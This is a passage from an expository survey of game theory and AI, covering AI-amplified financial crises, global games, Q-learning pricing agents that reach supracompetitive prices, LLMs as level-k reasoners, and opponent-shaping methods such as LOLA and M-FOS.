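Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, use the same sum in a model of financial markets where many institutions rely on AI. If their systems make the same mistake, they sell together and the price falls. A lower price can damage the asset's underlying value, for instance by making credit more expensive for the company. The systems then retrain on the new data and become more pessimistic. The model multiplies extreme losses by

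$$M=\frac{1}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{\phi\,\rho\,\beta}{\lambda'}$$

Here φ is the share of institutions using AI, ρ measures how similar their errors are, β is the strength of the feedback from price to value, and λ′ is how far a given amount of trading moves the price.

Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and put r between 0.15 and 0.35. The multiplier is then between 1.18 and 1.54, so feedback makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. The multiplier would rise sharply as r approached 1, reaching 3.3 at r = 0.7 and 10 at r = 0.9.

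The accuracy of these figures depends on the estimate of r, because any model with feedback produces a multiplier of this form, as Meng and Chen acknowledge. They infer β from how slowly gaps between price and value close, but such gaps could last for other reasons. It is also unclear why a larger λ′ makes r smaller in their formula, since by their definition it means that trades move prices more, which should strengthen the feedback. They interpret a fall in λ′ as a thinner market, although it would normally mean a deeper one.

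Their data support one part of the argument, that large US investors' portfolios have become more alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between these portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022, and it reached 0.131 during the Covid crisis. Because the data are quarterly holdings, they can't show whether trades triggered more trades within a day.

### How a little doubt selects one outcome

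In some markets two very different outcomes can each sustain themselves. If depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw and it fails, and if they expect it to survive, they stay and it survives. The theory of global games explains which outcome to expect when people have slightly different information. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, introduce it with an example by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in which two people decide separately whether to invest. Each one's payoff depends on the state of the economy, θ:

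| | Other invests | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | θ | θ − 1 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that both know θ exactly. If θ is above 1, investing is better whatever the other does, and if θ is below 0, staying out is better. In between, there are two equilibria, one where both invest and one where both stay out, and the payoffs don't determine which one they will expect.

Now suppose that each investor sees only a private estimate x, equal to θ plus a random error. There is no other information about θ, so the investor's best guess of θ is x. Investing is then worth

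$$x-\Pr(\text{other stays out}\mid x)$$

Suppose both investors use the same cutoff and invest only if their estimate is above it. An investor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower, and so expects the other to invest with probability one half. Investing and staying out must be equally good at that point, so the cutoff is 1/2.

Repeated reasoning rules out every other way of playing. Nobody with an estimate below 0 will invest. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, an investor with an estimate of 0.05 therefore sees at least a 36% chance that the other will stay out, so investing would lose money on average. The same calculation rules out investing at any estimate below 0.15. Once both investors know that, repeating the calculation raises this limit to 0.25, then 0.31, 0.36 and 0.40, and eventually 0.5. Investing is always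 worthwhile at estimates above 1, and similar reasoning lowers that threshold to 0.85, then 0.75 and 0.69, and eventually 0.5.

This process settles because it meets the convergence condition. Near 1/2, if one investor raises its cutoff slightly, the other's best cutoff rises by only 0.74 times as much. Smaller errors bring this ratio closer to 1 but never to 1, so the cutoffs settle at 1/2 however accurate the estimates are. If there were no errors, the ratio would be exactly 1, so each investor would want to match the other's cutoff, and any cutoff between 0 and 1 could be an equilibrium.

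The selected outcome can be bad for both. At θ = 0.4, each would gain 0.4 if both invested, but with errors of this size each invests only 16% of the time. Morris and Shin emphasise that people can reach this outcome without sophisticated reasoning. In a large group, each person only needs to treat every possible share of investors as equally likely and choose the best action on that basis.

The unique answer depends on people having mostly private information. Suppose that everyone also sees the same public forecast of θ, with an error of standard deviation τ, while private errors have standard deviation σ. Yildiz, in *Global Games*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for a single outcome:

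$$\frac{\sigma}{\tau^2\sqrt{1+\alpha}}<\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 2.5,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If σ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5, the left-hand side is about 0.29 and the outcome is unique. If σ and τ are both 0.1, so that the public forecast is as accurate as the private estimates, the left-hand side is 8.2, and a forecast near one half again allows two self-fulfilling outcomes. Each investor learns from a public forecast about the economy and also about what the other investors have seen. Morris and Shin use this to explain why markets seem to overreact when a central bank announces something that investors already knew.

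### AI and financial crises

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024, revised 2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a global game to study how AI might affect runs. Each trader decides whether to run, for example by selling assets or withdrawing money, or to stay. A crisis occurs if the share of traders who run exceeds the strength of the financial system, θ. Running pays 0. Staying costs c and brings in B if there is no crisis. A trader at the cutoff treats every share of runners between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so it puts the chance of avoiding a crisis at θ. Staying is worth Bθ − c, which makes the threshold

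$$\theta^*=\frac{c}{B}$$

If staying costs 1 and brings in 4, a crisis occurs whenever fewer than a quarter of traders could bring the system down by running.

Danielsson and Uthemann then say that AI might give traders more accurate private information. That would not move the threshold, but fewer traders would misjudge which side of it they are on, so either almost all would run or almost none would. A weakening system would look calm until almost everyone ran at once. AI systems might also draw on the same data and methods, which would make information more public and bring back self-fulfilling outcomes.

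The last change concerns speed. Let μ be the share of traders using AI, and suppose that their attempts to run always succeed while a human's attempt succeeds with probability p. The threshold becomes

$$\theta^*=\frac{c}{B}\left[(1-\mu)\,p+\mu\right]$$

When c/B is 0.25 and p is 0.6, it rises from 0.15 with only human traders to 0.20 when half of traders use AI and 0.25 when all do. Faster traders can withdraw more money before the system responds, so a system that would have survived a human panic fails.

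All traders in this model choose once and at the same time, so it doesn't include the race to be first that Danielsson and Uthemann discuss. The model also assumes that AI is a rational profit-maximiser that responds correctly to what others might have seen. Experiments that put AI agents into run games can test that assumption.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others would actually do, even in situations that never arise. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proposed a weaker standard in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). In a self-confirming equilibrium, players' beliefs have to fit only what they observe, and can be wrong about what would follow an action that nobody takes.

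Suppose two sellers in the standard pricing game each charge the monopoly price and earn 0.337 per round. Seller A is patient and believes that any price cut would start a permanent price war, so it doesn't cut. If B's price is actually fixed, A could earn 0.412 in every round by undercutting. But A never learns this because it never tries, and everything it sees is consistent with its belief. The high price lasts even though B would not retaliate against a cut.

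Wrong beliefs can keep prices low just as well. Two sellers at the competitive price may each assume that the other would ignore a price increase, so neither raises its price or learns whether the other would have followed.

Experiments can break such an outcome, but only if an agent tries the untested action often enough to learn its long-run effect. If A cuts its price for one round and B happens to be testing a low price in the same round, A's mistaken belief will look correct. Learning software typically experiments less over time, so mistakes that survive the early rounds may become permanent.

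### Cycles and chaos

Agents can also keep reacting to each other without settling. In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole analyse two far-sighted sellers of identical products who take turns setting prices. Each price stays fixed until that seller's next turn, and the cheaper seller serves the whole market. The sellers may undercut each other step by step until the price reaches cost and neither earns a profit. One must raise its price to restore profits, but the other will then undercut it and take the first profitable sales, so each waits for the other to go first. Eventually one raises its price sharply, and the undercutting begins again.

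Economists call this an Edgeworth price cycle and have reported such cycles in many countries' gasoline markets and in auctions for search advertising. Two features of the game produce the cycle. Because the products are identical, a tiny price cut wins every customer, so undercutting doesn't slow down near the competitive price as it does in the standard pricing game. And because each price is a short commitment, a seller that raises its price can count on the other to respond. Average prices stay above cost, and Maskin and Tirole describe their model as a theory of tacit collusion. The model also has equilibria with a steady high price.

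The sellers in that model know the game and plan ahead. Learners' play can be much less regular, as Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer showed for rock-paper-scissors in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002). Their players gradually shift toward whichever moves have earned more. If one leans toward rock, the other drifts toward paper, which draws the first toward scissors, and so on. This motion is regular when a tie pays both players nothing, but it can become chaotic when a tie gives one player a gain and the other an equal loss. A tiny difference in the starting strategies then eventually leads to completely different play, so even an outsider who knew both learning rules exactly couldn't forecast far ahead.

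In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013), Tobias Galla and Farmer looked for the conditions that produce chaos. They generated two-player games with many possible moves and random payoffs, then let the players learn by reinforcement. If the players forgot old experience quickly, they settled on a single outcome. With longer memories, the result depended on whether their payoffs tended to rise together. If they did, the players settled on one of a very large number of stable outcomes, depending on where they started. If one player's gain was usually the other's loss, play was often chaotic, and total payoffs alternated between quiet periods and sudden bursts like those in financial markets.

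Most markets are more orderly than a random game. Morris and Shin, citing Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, note that if actions are strategic complements, players are alike and there is only one symmetric equilibrium, then repeatedly ruling out bad strategies leaves only that equilibrium. A single round of the standard pricing game meets these conditions, so chaos is unlikely among sellers who learn only about the current round. But sellers who remember past prices can use many more strategies, including punishments, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will settle.

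### Learned values in place of beliefs

Much of this theory describes agents that hold beliefs about each other, but a Q-learner has no literal beliefs about its rival. No entry in its table represents what the rival thinks or will do next. An economist might find that a Q-learner behaves like a level-2 player, but that would describe its prices, not how it chose them.

Some results carry over anyway. The convergence condition applies to reactions whatever their cause, and a researcher can measure b for a trained agent by changing the rival's price and recording the response. Self-confirming equilibrium has a close counterpart, because a table entry that the agent hasn't updated for a long time can deter it from an action just as a mistaken belief would. The global-games argument is harder to transfer, because a Q-learner could find the right cutoff only by experiencing many runs, and real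 crises are rare.

Language models can state their beliefs, so researchers can compare a model's stated beliefs about a rival with its actions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a study in which leading models guessed around 18 in guessing games where people guessed around 37. The target among those people would have been about 25, so the models reasoned too many steps ahead to win.

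Teo's own experiments used models from Qwen 2.5, an older open family, in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. In a ten-round game where players contribute to a shared fund, people usually give less as they see others holding back. The models gave the same amount or more as the game went on, and they still contributed in the last round, when there was no future cooperation left to protect. Teo concludes that the models pick a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and keep to it instead of revising their beliefs between rounds. This may not apply to other models, since those in a 25-model benchmark that Teo also cites did stop cooperating in the final round.

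Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, in games where each level of reasoning leads to a different action. In one game, a player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and gets a large bonus for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. When the models received a description of the opponent's level, they reasoned accurately at all ten levels, far deeper than people usually go. When they had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves, with some random variation, their accuracy fell sharply. Most of their errors came from using the wrong number of reasoning steps, and they rarely miscalculated a best reply. Pricing software usually faces the second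 task, since it has a rival's past prices but no description of how the rival reasons.

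## Simulations of reinforcement-learning pricing agents

Q-learners also have only a rival's past prices to learn from. No theorem establishes how two of them will eventually behave in a pricing game, so researchers train them in simulations and observe the results.

### The founding experiment

Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learners play the standard pricing game with 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 (slightly below the competitive price) to 1.97 (slightly above the monopoly price). A session ended once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds. Sessions lasted from 400,000 to several million rounds and were longer when the agents experimented more.

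The team tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation rate. The average profit index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, and was about 0.85 in the setting they studied most closely. In 28% of the sessions in that setting, both agents settled on the same constant price. In another 37% they settled on two different prices, and in the rest their prices cycled, usually repeating every two rounds.

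Because high prices can also result from bad learning, the team checked what happened when collusion couldn't be profitable. With a discount factor of 0.35, just below the 0.39 a trigger strategy requires, the profit index fell to 0.16. That is nearly competitive, since two sellers who both charge the lowest available price above the competitive one score 0.12. Agents without memory, which can't respond to a price cut, also ended up close to the competitive outcome.

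The team then tested how trained agents respond to a price cut. It switched off learning, so each agent kept playing the policy it had learned, and forced one agent to undercut for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other agent cut its price by about 13% in the next round, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The undercutter, now free to choose again, also charged a low price. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The undercutter gained at first but lost more afterwards, so its discounted profit fell by 3% to 4% on average. Across all sessions, the cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

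Calvano and colleagues interpret the low prices as punishment. After a small forced cut, both agents then charged even less than the forced price. They argue that a system simply returning to its resting point would not first move further from it. Profits also tended to be higher in settings where the agents responded to a cut more harshly, with a correlation of 0.76. The agents never learned trigger strategies, which punish a cut forever. If they had, a random experiment during training would soon have set off the punishment and left both agents stuck at low prices.

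High prices survived most changes to the market:

| Change to the market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 0.76 |
| Demand varies at random | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Products are identical | above 0.77 |
| 100 possible prices | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

Random entry and exit weakened the punishments most. Agents in that market responded only mildly to price cuts, and a sizable fraction of the cuts were profitable.

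### When sellers take turns

Competing programs rarely update their prices at the same moment. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein 2018, published in 2021) therefore has two Q-learners take turns setting prices, as in Maskin and Tirole's model. Production costs nothing, and each agent sees only its rival's current price. With seven possible prices from 0 to 1, each agent's Q-table has 49 cells, compared with 3,375 in the standard game.

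After 500,000 rounds, 667 of 1,000 pairs were in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, meaning that neither agent could have earned more by changing its policy alone. In 241 of these pairs, joint profit was at its maximum. When Klein forced a price cut in those 241 pairs, prices spiralled down and later returned to the monopoly level. The average price recovered gradually, but the price in each pair jumped back suddenly.

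With 25 possible prices, most pairs ended in Edgeworth price cycles instead. Maskin and Tirole's sellers randomise over when to raise the price again, but a Q-learner can't learn to randomise. One agent in each pair therefore made every costly price increase while the other waited and earned more. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but almost no pair was in equilibrium, because the agent that kept raising the price could have earned more with a different plan.

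### Other explanations for high prices

Several economists doubt that punishment keeps these prices high. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, 2023) studies Q-learners that store energy and trade it at the market price. According to *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), Abada and Lambin suggest that such agents reach high prices partly because they explore too little.

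If so, more experimentation should lower prices, but in Calvano and colleagues' sessions it generally didn't. Profits tended to be highest when the agents experimented a lot and learned slowly, and fell only when the team pushed these settings too far. But random experiments are mostly isolated, so an agent is very unlikely to try a long series of unusual prices and may never find a profitable plan that requires one.

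Too little experience can also keep prices low. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held training at two million rounds and increased the number of possible prices, which left fewer experiments for each cell of the table. The price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. If both sellers charged the price corresponding to 0.24, their profit index would be about 0.37, well below the 0.70 that Calvano and colleagues found with 100 prices when they let training run until the agents settled.

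*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024), by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, focuses on how agents update their estimates. If two Q-learners both charge 1.93, each learns that 1.93 earned 0.34, but not that 1.66 would have earned 0.41. An agent with an estimate of demand could calculate the second figure and update its value for 1.66 as well. When Asker and colleagues had short-sighted agents update this way, prices fell to the competitive level.

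Their result shows that high prices can come from missing information. It is less informative about patient agents, for which an undercut that raises profit today may reduce it by more later. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues add in a reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, that Asker's agents explored mechanically, while agents that experiment at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Mechanical exploration can happen when an agent starts with very high estimates for every price. Each price it tries is worse than estimated, so it tries another. When Calvano and colleagues started their own agents this way and turned off random experiments, the agents colluded almost perfectly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that the team later classed high prices of this kind as spurious.

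In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2023), Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza attribute high prices to errors that two learners share. Suppose two agents without memory both charge a low price. Both earn little, so both lower their estimates of what that price earns at about the same time. They may then switch to a high price together and find it profitable. Neither has learned that the high price is profitable only while the other charges it too. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, and it does not require the agents to punish each other.

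Coupling alone can't easily explain the high prices in the standard game, since Calvano and colleagues' agents without memory earned little more than the competitive profit. But it predicts that coordination is specific to the pair of agents that trained together, which researchers can test by pairing trained agents with new partners.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) found a related effect with upper confidence bound algorithms. As Klein describes their simulations, when sales data contain little noise, two such algorithms come to rate the same prices as promising and test them at the same time, so neither learns what it would earn by undercutting the other. With more noise, they stop testing the same prices at the same time and can learn this. This is less likely to explain the behavior of Calvano's agents, because each of them drew its random experiments independently.

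None of these accounts rules out punishment in the standard game, but the forced price cut doesn't establish it either. Den Boer and colleagues show that strategies without a punishment scheme can produce the same sequence of a price cut, a low-price response and a recovery.

### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the standard game and tested them with learning switched off. The forced price cut worked as in the original experiment. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average from about 1.78. In 98% of pairs, both prices returned to their earlier pattern.

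They then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. A price rise gives the rival more customers, but in 960 pairs the rival's price still dropped, to about 1.51 on average, and then recovered as it had after a cut. Epivent and Lambin had already found price wars after price rises. The response therefore can't be specific to undercutting, though it could still be part of a scheme that punishes any departure from the usual prices.

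The recovery has a simpler explanation. Two frozen policies always respond to the same pair of prices in the same way, and there are only 225 possible price pairs, so from any starting prices they must eventually settle into constant prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of policies, there was only one such pattern, so prices had to return to it after any disturbance.

To see how much of this came from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on tables filled with random numbers:

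| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Prices returned to where they were | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average rounds until they returned | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns that ended at a price index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Even untrained tables usually return, so recovery is weak evidence of a plan to restore cooperation. Training made the return faster and more reliable, and it more often led to higher prices. Calvano and colleagues had reported much the same pattern: 92% of sessions reached their long-run prices from any starting point. They saw this as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation. Their argument about small cuts is also less persuasive, because prices can reach a table's resting point by any route, including one that first passes through lower prices.

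The response could deter undercutting whatever its cause. A single forced price cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%. The undercutter gained 0.035 in discounted profit in the first round and lost 0.208 afterwards. But an agent doesn't have to return to its old policy after one cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan against each partner's frozen policy, taking all the partner's reactions into account. It raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by 93.7% at most. Only 124 of 2,048 agents were already playing their best plan, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

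This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium at the prices they charged, and that the average agent gave up only 0.2% of its possible profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original calculation changed one price at a time and assumed the agent would follow its learned policy afterwards. If no single change helps in any of the 225 situations, the policy is optimal. But if a researcher checks only the situations that the pair normally reaches, the check may miss a better plan that takes the agent out of those situations for good.

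If an agent's policy responds badly to a price war, a single price cut looks less profitable than it could be, because the calculation includes those bad responses. An agent that also changed its later responses might profit from the same cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reports a similar finding using a learning algorithm instead of the exact calculation. With its rival's strategy held fixed, one agent learned to exploit the collusive strategy using a plan more complex than a single undercut.

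The size of the gain depends partly on training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most pairs for a fixed two million rounds and regularly reset the starting prices. In five pairs trained until they met Calvano's stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4% on average, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Both figures are for a partner that never learns, and one that kept learning might stop being exploitable.

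### New partners

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched frozen agents from different pairs 2,000 times, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. This suggests that the agents had not learned a general way to collude, which should have worked with any other agent that had learned it too. The index fell just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled at the same price. Such agents might hold that price if they started there, but from most other starting points they no longer returned to it.

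An earlier test by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, with 20 possible prices, gave a similar result. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe it, collusion carried over to new partners when each agent could see only its own last price. Such an agent can't respond to its rival's price, so its high price can't depend on punishing a rival's price cut.

Calvano and colleagues had also re-matched their agents, but they left learning on and turned off only the experiments. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, which is close to the other team's result, because two sellers at a price index of 0.134 would have a profit index of about 0.21. The agents then adapted to their new partners, and profits settled slightly below their original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Profits recovered fully if the team turned experiments back on.

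The particular pattern of prices is fragile, but the learning process can produce another. If a regulator forced firms to change algorithms, prices might fall only until the new algorithms adapted to each other.

### Do the agents anticipate each other?

A Q-learner anticipates its partner in the narrow sense that its estimate of a price cut's value reflects how the partner responded in training. Impatient or memoryless agents earn low profits, which suggests that high prices in the standard game depend on this anticipation.

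A reinforcement-learning pricing agent learns only what tends to follow its own prices when it plays one particular partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether such agents could recognise a real threat. They paired each agent with a scripted seller that started at a high price and used a trigger strategy. Of 2,048 agents, 77% undercut the scripted seller within four rounds, and none of those agents cooperated again.

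The test is hard for a frozen agent because it can't learn about its new rival. The test may also start in a situation the agent rarely met in training, where its estimates are poor. However, the agents did badly against all kinds of unfamiliar rivals. Across nine scripted opponents, the average price index ranged only from 0.12 against a seller that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. An agent that could predict how each rival would react should have varied its play more from one rival to another.

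Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand that fit in the agents' 3,375-cell tables. One charges the competitive price for as long as the rival undercuts and then forgives, while the other never forgives. Training produced neither rule, so the size of the tables doesn't explain the agents' limits. As the agents experimented less, they visited fewer situations, and most of their estimates for the rest stayed unreliable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the result resembles a self-confirming equilibrium.

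Agents can do better when they have less to learn. In Klein's market with seven prices, two-thirds of pairs, using tables of 49 cells, reached an equilibrium, where neither agent could do better by switching plans. With 25 prices and 625 cells, almost none did. Klein's market differs from the standard game in other ways, but the comparison suggests that simple markets make it easier for Q-learners to find punishments that fully deter undercutting.

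### Whether firms would choose these algorithms

In most of these simulations, the researcher gives both sellers the same algorithm with the same settings. A real firm chooses its own and bears any losses from its software's experiments on live customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) let each of two firms choose a learning rate, an experimentation rate and a discount factor for its Q-learner. They counted profits from all 40,000 rounds, including the early ones. In the only equilibrium, prices were slightly above the competitive level. They conclude that firms would have to coordinate their settings to reach the high prices found in earlier work. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* similarly reports that the first alternative pricing rule it tested outperformed Q-learning.

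Firms may do better if they train their software before using it. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained 1,000 Q-learning policies at no cost to the firms. They sorted the policies by how well each had colluded with its training partner and how well it held up against a rival that tried to exploit it. Each firm then chose a type of policy and how fast the policy would keep learning. The policies faced new partners for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

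When both firms had a cost of 1, in one equilibrium both chose a colluding policy that adapted quickly, and the profit index was about 0.70. In another, firms mixed several types of policy and the index was about 0.50. Collusion can therefore persist even when policies face new partners and firms choose their software freely. Profits were lower when the policies started with pessimistic estimates, which made them slower to adapt towards cooperation.

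Collusion disappeared when one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8. The lower-cost firm did best with a policy that priced competitively, and the other firm chose policies that were hard to exploit. Calvano and colleagues found a profit index of 0.76 with a much larger cost difference, but their lower-cost seller couldn't switch to another algorithm. Even Luo and colleagues' firms have unusual advantages, because they know each other's costs and use policies that were trained in exactly the market where they later compete.

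### Faster learning

Training in Calvano and colleagues' experiments typically took 850,000 rounds. A retailer setting one price every 15 minutes would need about 24 years to complete that many, while Q-learning traders in financial markets could do so in days. Retailers would have to train their software in a simulation or use an algorithm that learns faster.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) uses soft actor-critic, a method that replaces the table with neural networks. One network estimates the value of each price and another chooses prices. Because the networks treat nearby prices as similar, the result of one round changes the estimates for many prices. The method also experiments more when it is less certain what to do.

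After 50,000 rounds, the average profit index was about 0.30, with individual runs between 0.10 and 0.60. The agents learned much faster than Q-learning agents do, but random pricing would have given an index of about 0.40. Frick also forced each agent to undercut for one round. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, and in those tests the rival usually responded with a low price before both prices gradually recovered. In the other tests, undercutting raised profit, but usually by only hundredths of a percent.

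The 36% is hard to interpret as progress in learning to punish, because the cut was already unprofitable in 41% of tests after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive. Frick also checked cuts repeated for five rounds, and 83% of the single cuts that were unprofitable remained so when repeated. But the study doesn't calculate the best possible plan, and the Q-learners' apparent deterrence failed against such a plan.

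Agents can learn to charge high prices quickly without learning to punish rivals for undercutting. Frick reports that proximal policy optimisation, another neural-network method, reached a profit index above 0.80 in only about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever its rival did, which leaves it open to undercutting. If reaching high prices took even 50,000 rounds, a firm that set one price an hour and learned only from live sales would wait nearly six years for them.

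Real markets also change while the software learns, but most of these simulations keep costs fixed, so a price cut can only be an experiment or an attempt to win customers. Calvano and colleagues point out that a real seller might cut its price because its costs have fallen, and a rival that can't see those costs wouldn't know whether to retaliate. *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* adds random costs to Klein's market. When costs vary only a little, the agents still settle on a fixed price or a price cycle, but as uncertainty grows, price wars become the only outcome.

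## Experiments with agents trained to influence how a rival learns

Nothing in Q-learning represents how a seller's prices change what its rival learns. Opponent shaping means choosing actions for exactly that effect.

Researchers usually test it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
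|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 |

Defecting always earns a player 1 more in that round than cooperating, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two sellers who can charge only the monopoly price or the competitive price face the same kind of choice, where charging the monopoly price counts as cooperating. AI researchers generally treat cooperation in this game as a success, but cooperation between sellers would mean higher prices for their customers.

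A simple strategy for the repeated game consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A naive learner adjusts its five probabilities in whichever direction raises its own long-run payoff, treating the other player's strategy as fixed. Two naive learners usually end up defecting.

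### The LOLA update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first well-known shaping method, LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the players' strategies and V₁ and V₂ their long-run payoffs. A naive player 1 follows the ordinary gradient, with step size α:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1+\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

A LOLA player expects its rival to take a naive step of this kind, with step size η:

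$$\Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

It then tries to raise the payoff it will have after that step, which is approximately

$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)\approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)+(\Delta\theta_2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

The rival's step depends on θ₁, because the direction that pays the rival best depends on how player 1 plays. Taking this into account gives the LOLA update:

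$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1+\alpha\Big[\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\Big]$$

The added term multiplies two things: how much player 1 gains when the rival's strategy changes, and how much player 1's strategy alters the rival's next update. (Foerster and colleagues leave out a further term, for how the first of these itself depends on θ₁.)

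In Brown and MacKay's example market, a strategy can be a single price, and the competitive price is 1. Seller A gains 0.5p_A for each unit that B's price rises, and each unit on A's own price raises B's next update by 0.5η, so LOLA adds 0.25ηp_A to A's gradient. The ordinary gradient is zero at the competitive price, so this positive term makes A raise its price. If η is 2/3, which takes a naive B to its best reply in one step, A settles at 1.14 and B at 1.05, the same prices as if A had committed to its price in advance. If both sellers use LOLA, each charges 1.20 and earns 0.84, compared with 0.75 under competition.

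In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, strategies can also respond to the previous round, so there is more to gain from shaping. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two naive learners averaged −1.99 per round. A LOLA agent earned −1.28 against a naive learner's −1.54, both better than under mutual defection. Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each, close to full cooperation, and mostly learned tit-for-tat. An agent that anticipated LOLA updates instead of naive ones gained nothing by doing so, earning −1.17 against a LOLA agent's −1.14.

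These agents could see each other's exact strategies, which competing firms normally can't. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to estimate the rival's strategy from its moves. They used the Coin Game, in which two players on a small grid earn a point for each coin they pick up, but lose two points whenever the other player takes a coin of their color. Among the coins picked up by LOLA agents that could see the rival's strategy, about 80% were the agent's own color. For agents that relied on estimates, the share was about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from players who ignore color.

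### Treating the rival's learning as the environment

LOLA looks only one update ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the rival's whole learning process as a larger game, in which each move is a complete strategy for the prisoner's dilemma. The shaping agent, M-FOS, chooses a strategy, the rival plays against it and updates its own, and M-FOS then chooses again. M-FOS learns by trial and error to maximise its total payoff over 100 such moves. It doesn't need to know the rival's learning rule, although in the matrix games it sees the rival's current strategy.

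| Pairing in the prisoner's dilemma | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperates, then alternates between defecting and a strategy that makes cooperation barely worthwhile for the naive learner. Because the naive learner moves only part of the way to its best reply at each update, it keeps cooperating at the wrong times and ends up with less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. A no-regret learner would not fall below −2 in the long run.

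The evidence that M-FOS beats LOLA is weaker. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better result for each pairing. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA earned almost the same, −1.03 and −1.02.

Cooperation between two M-FOS agents also depended on how they trained. Each agent first trained against naive learners and gradually faced the other M-FOS agent more often, and most pairs learned something like tit-for-tat. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) distinguishes two algorithms, one that commonly exploits naive learners and one that leads to reciprocity.

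### When a shaper is wrong about its rival

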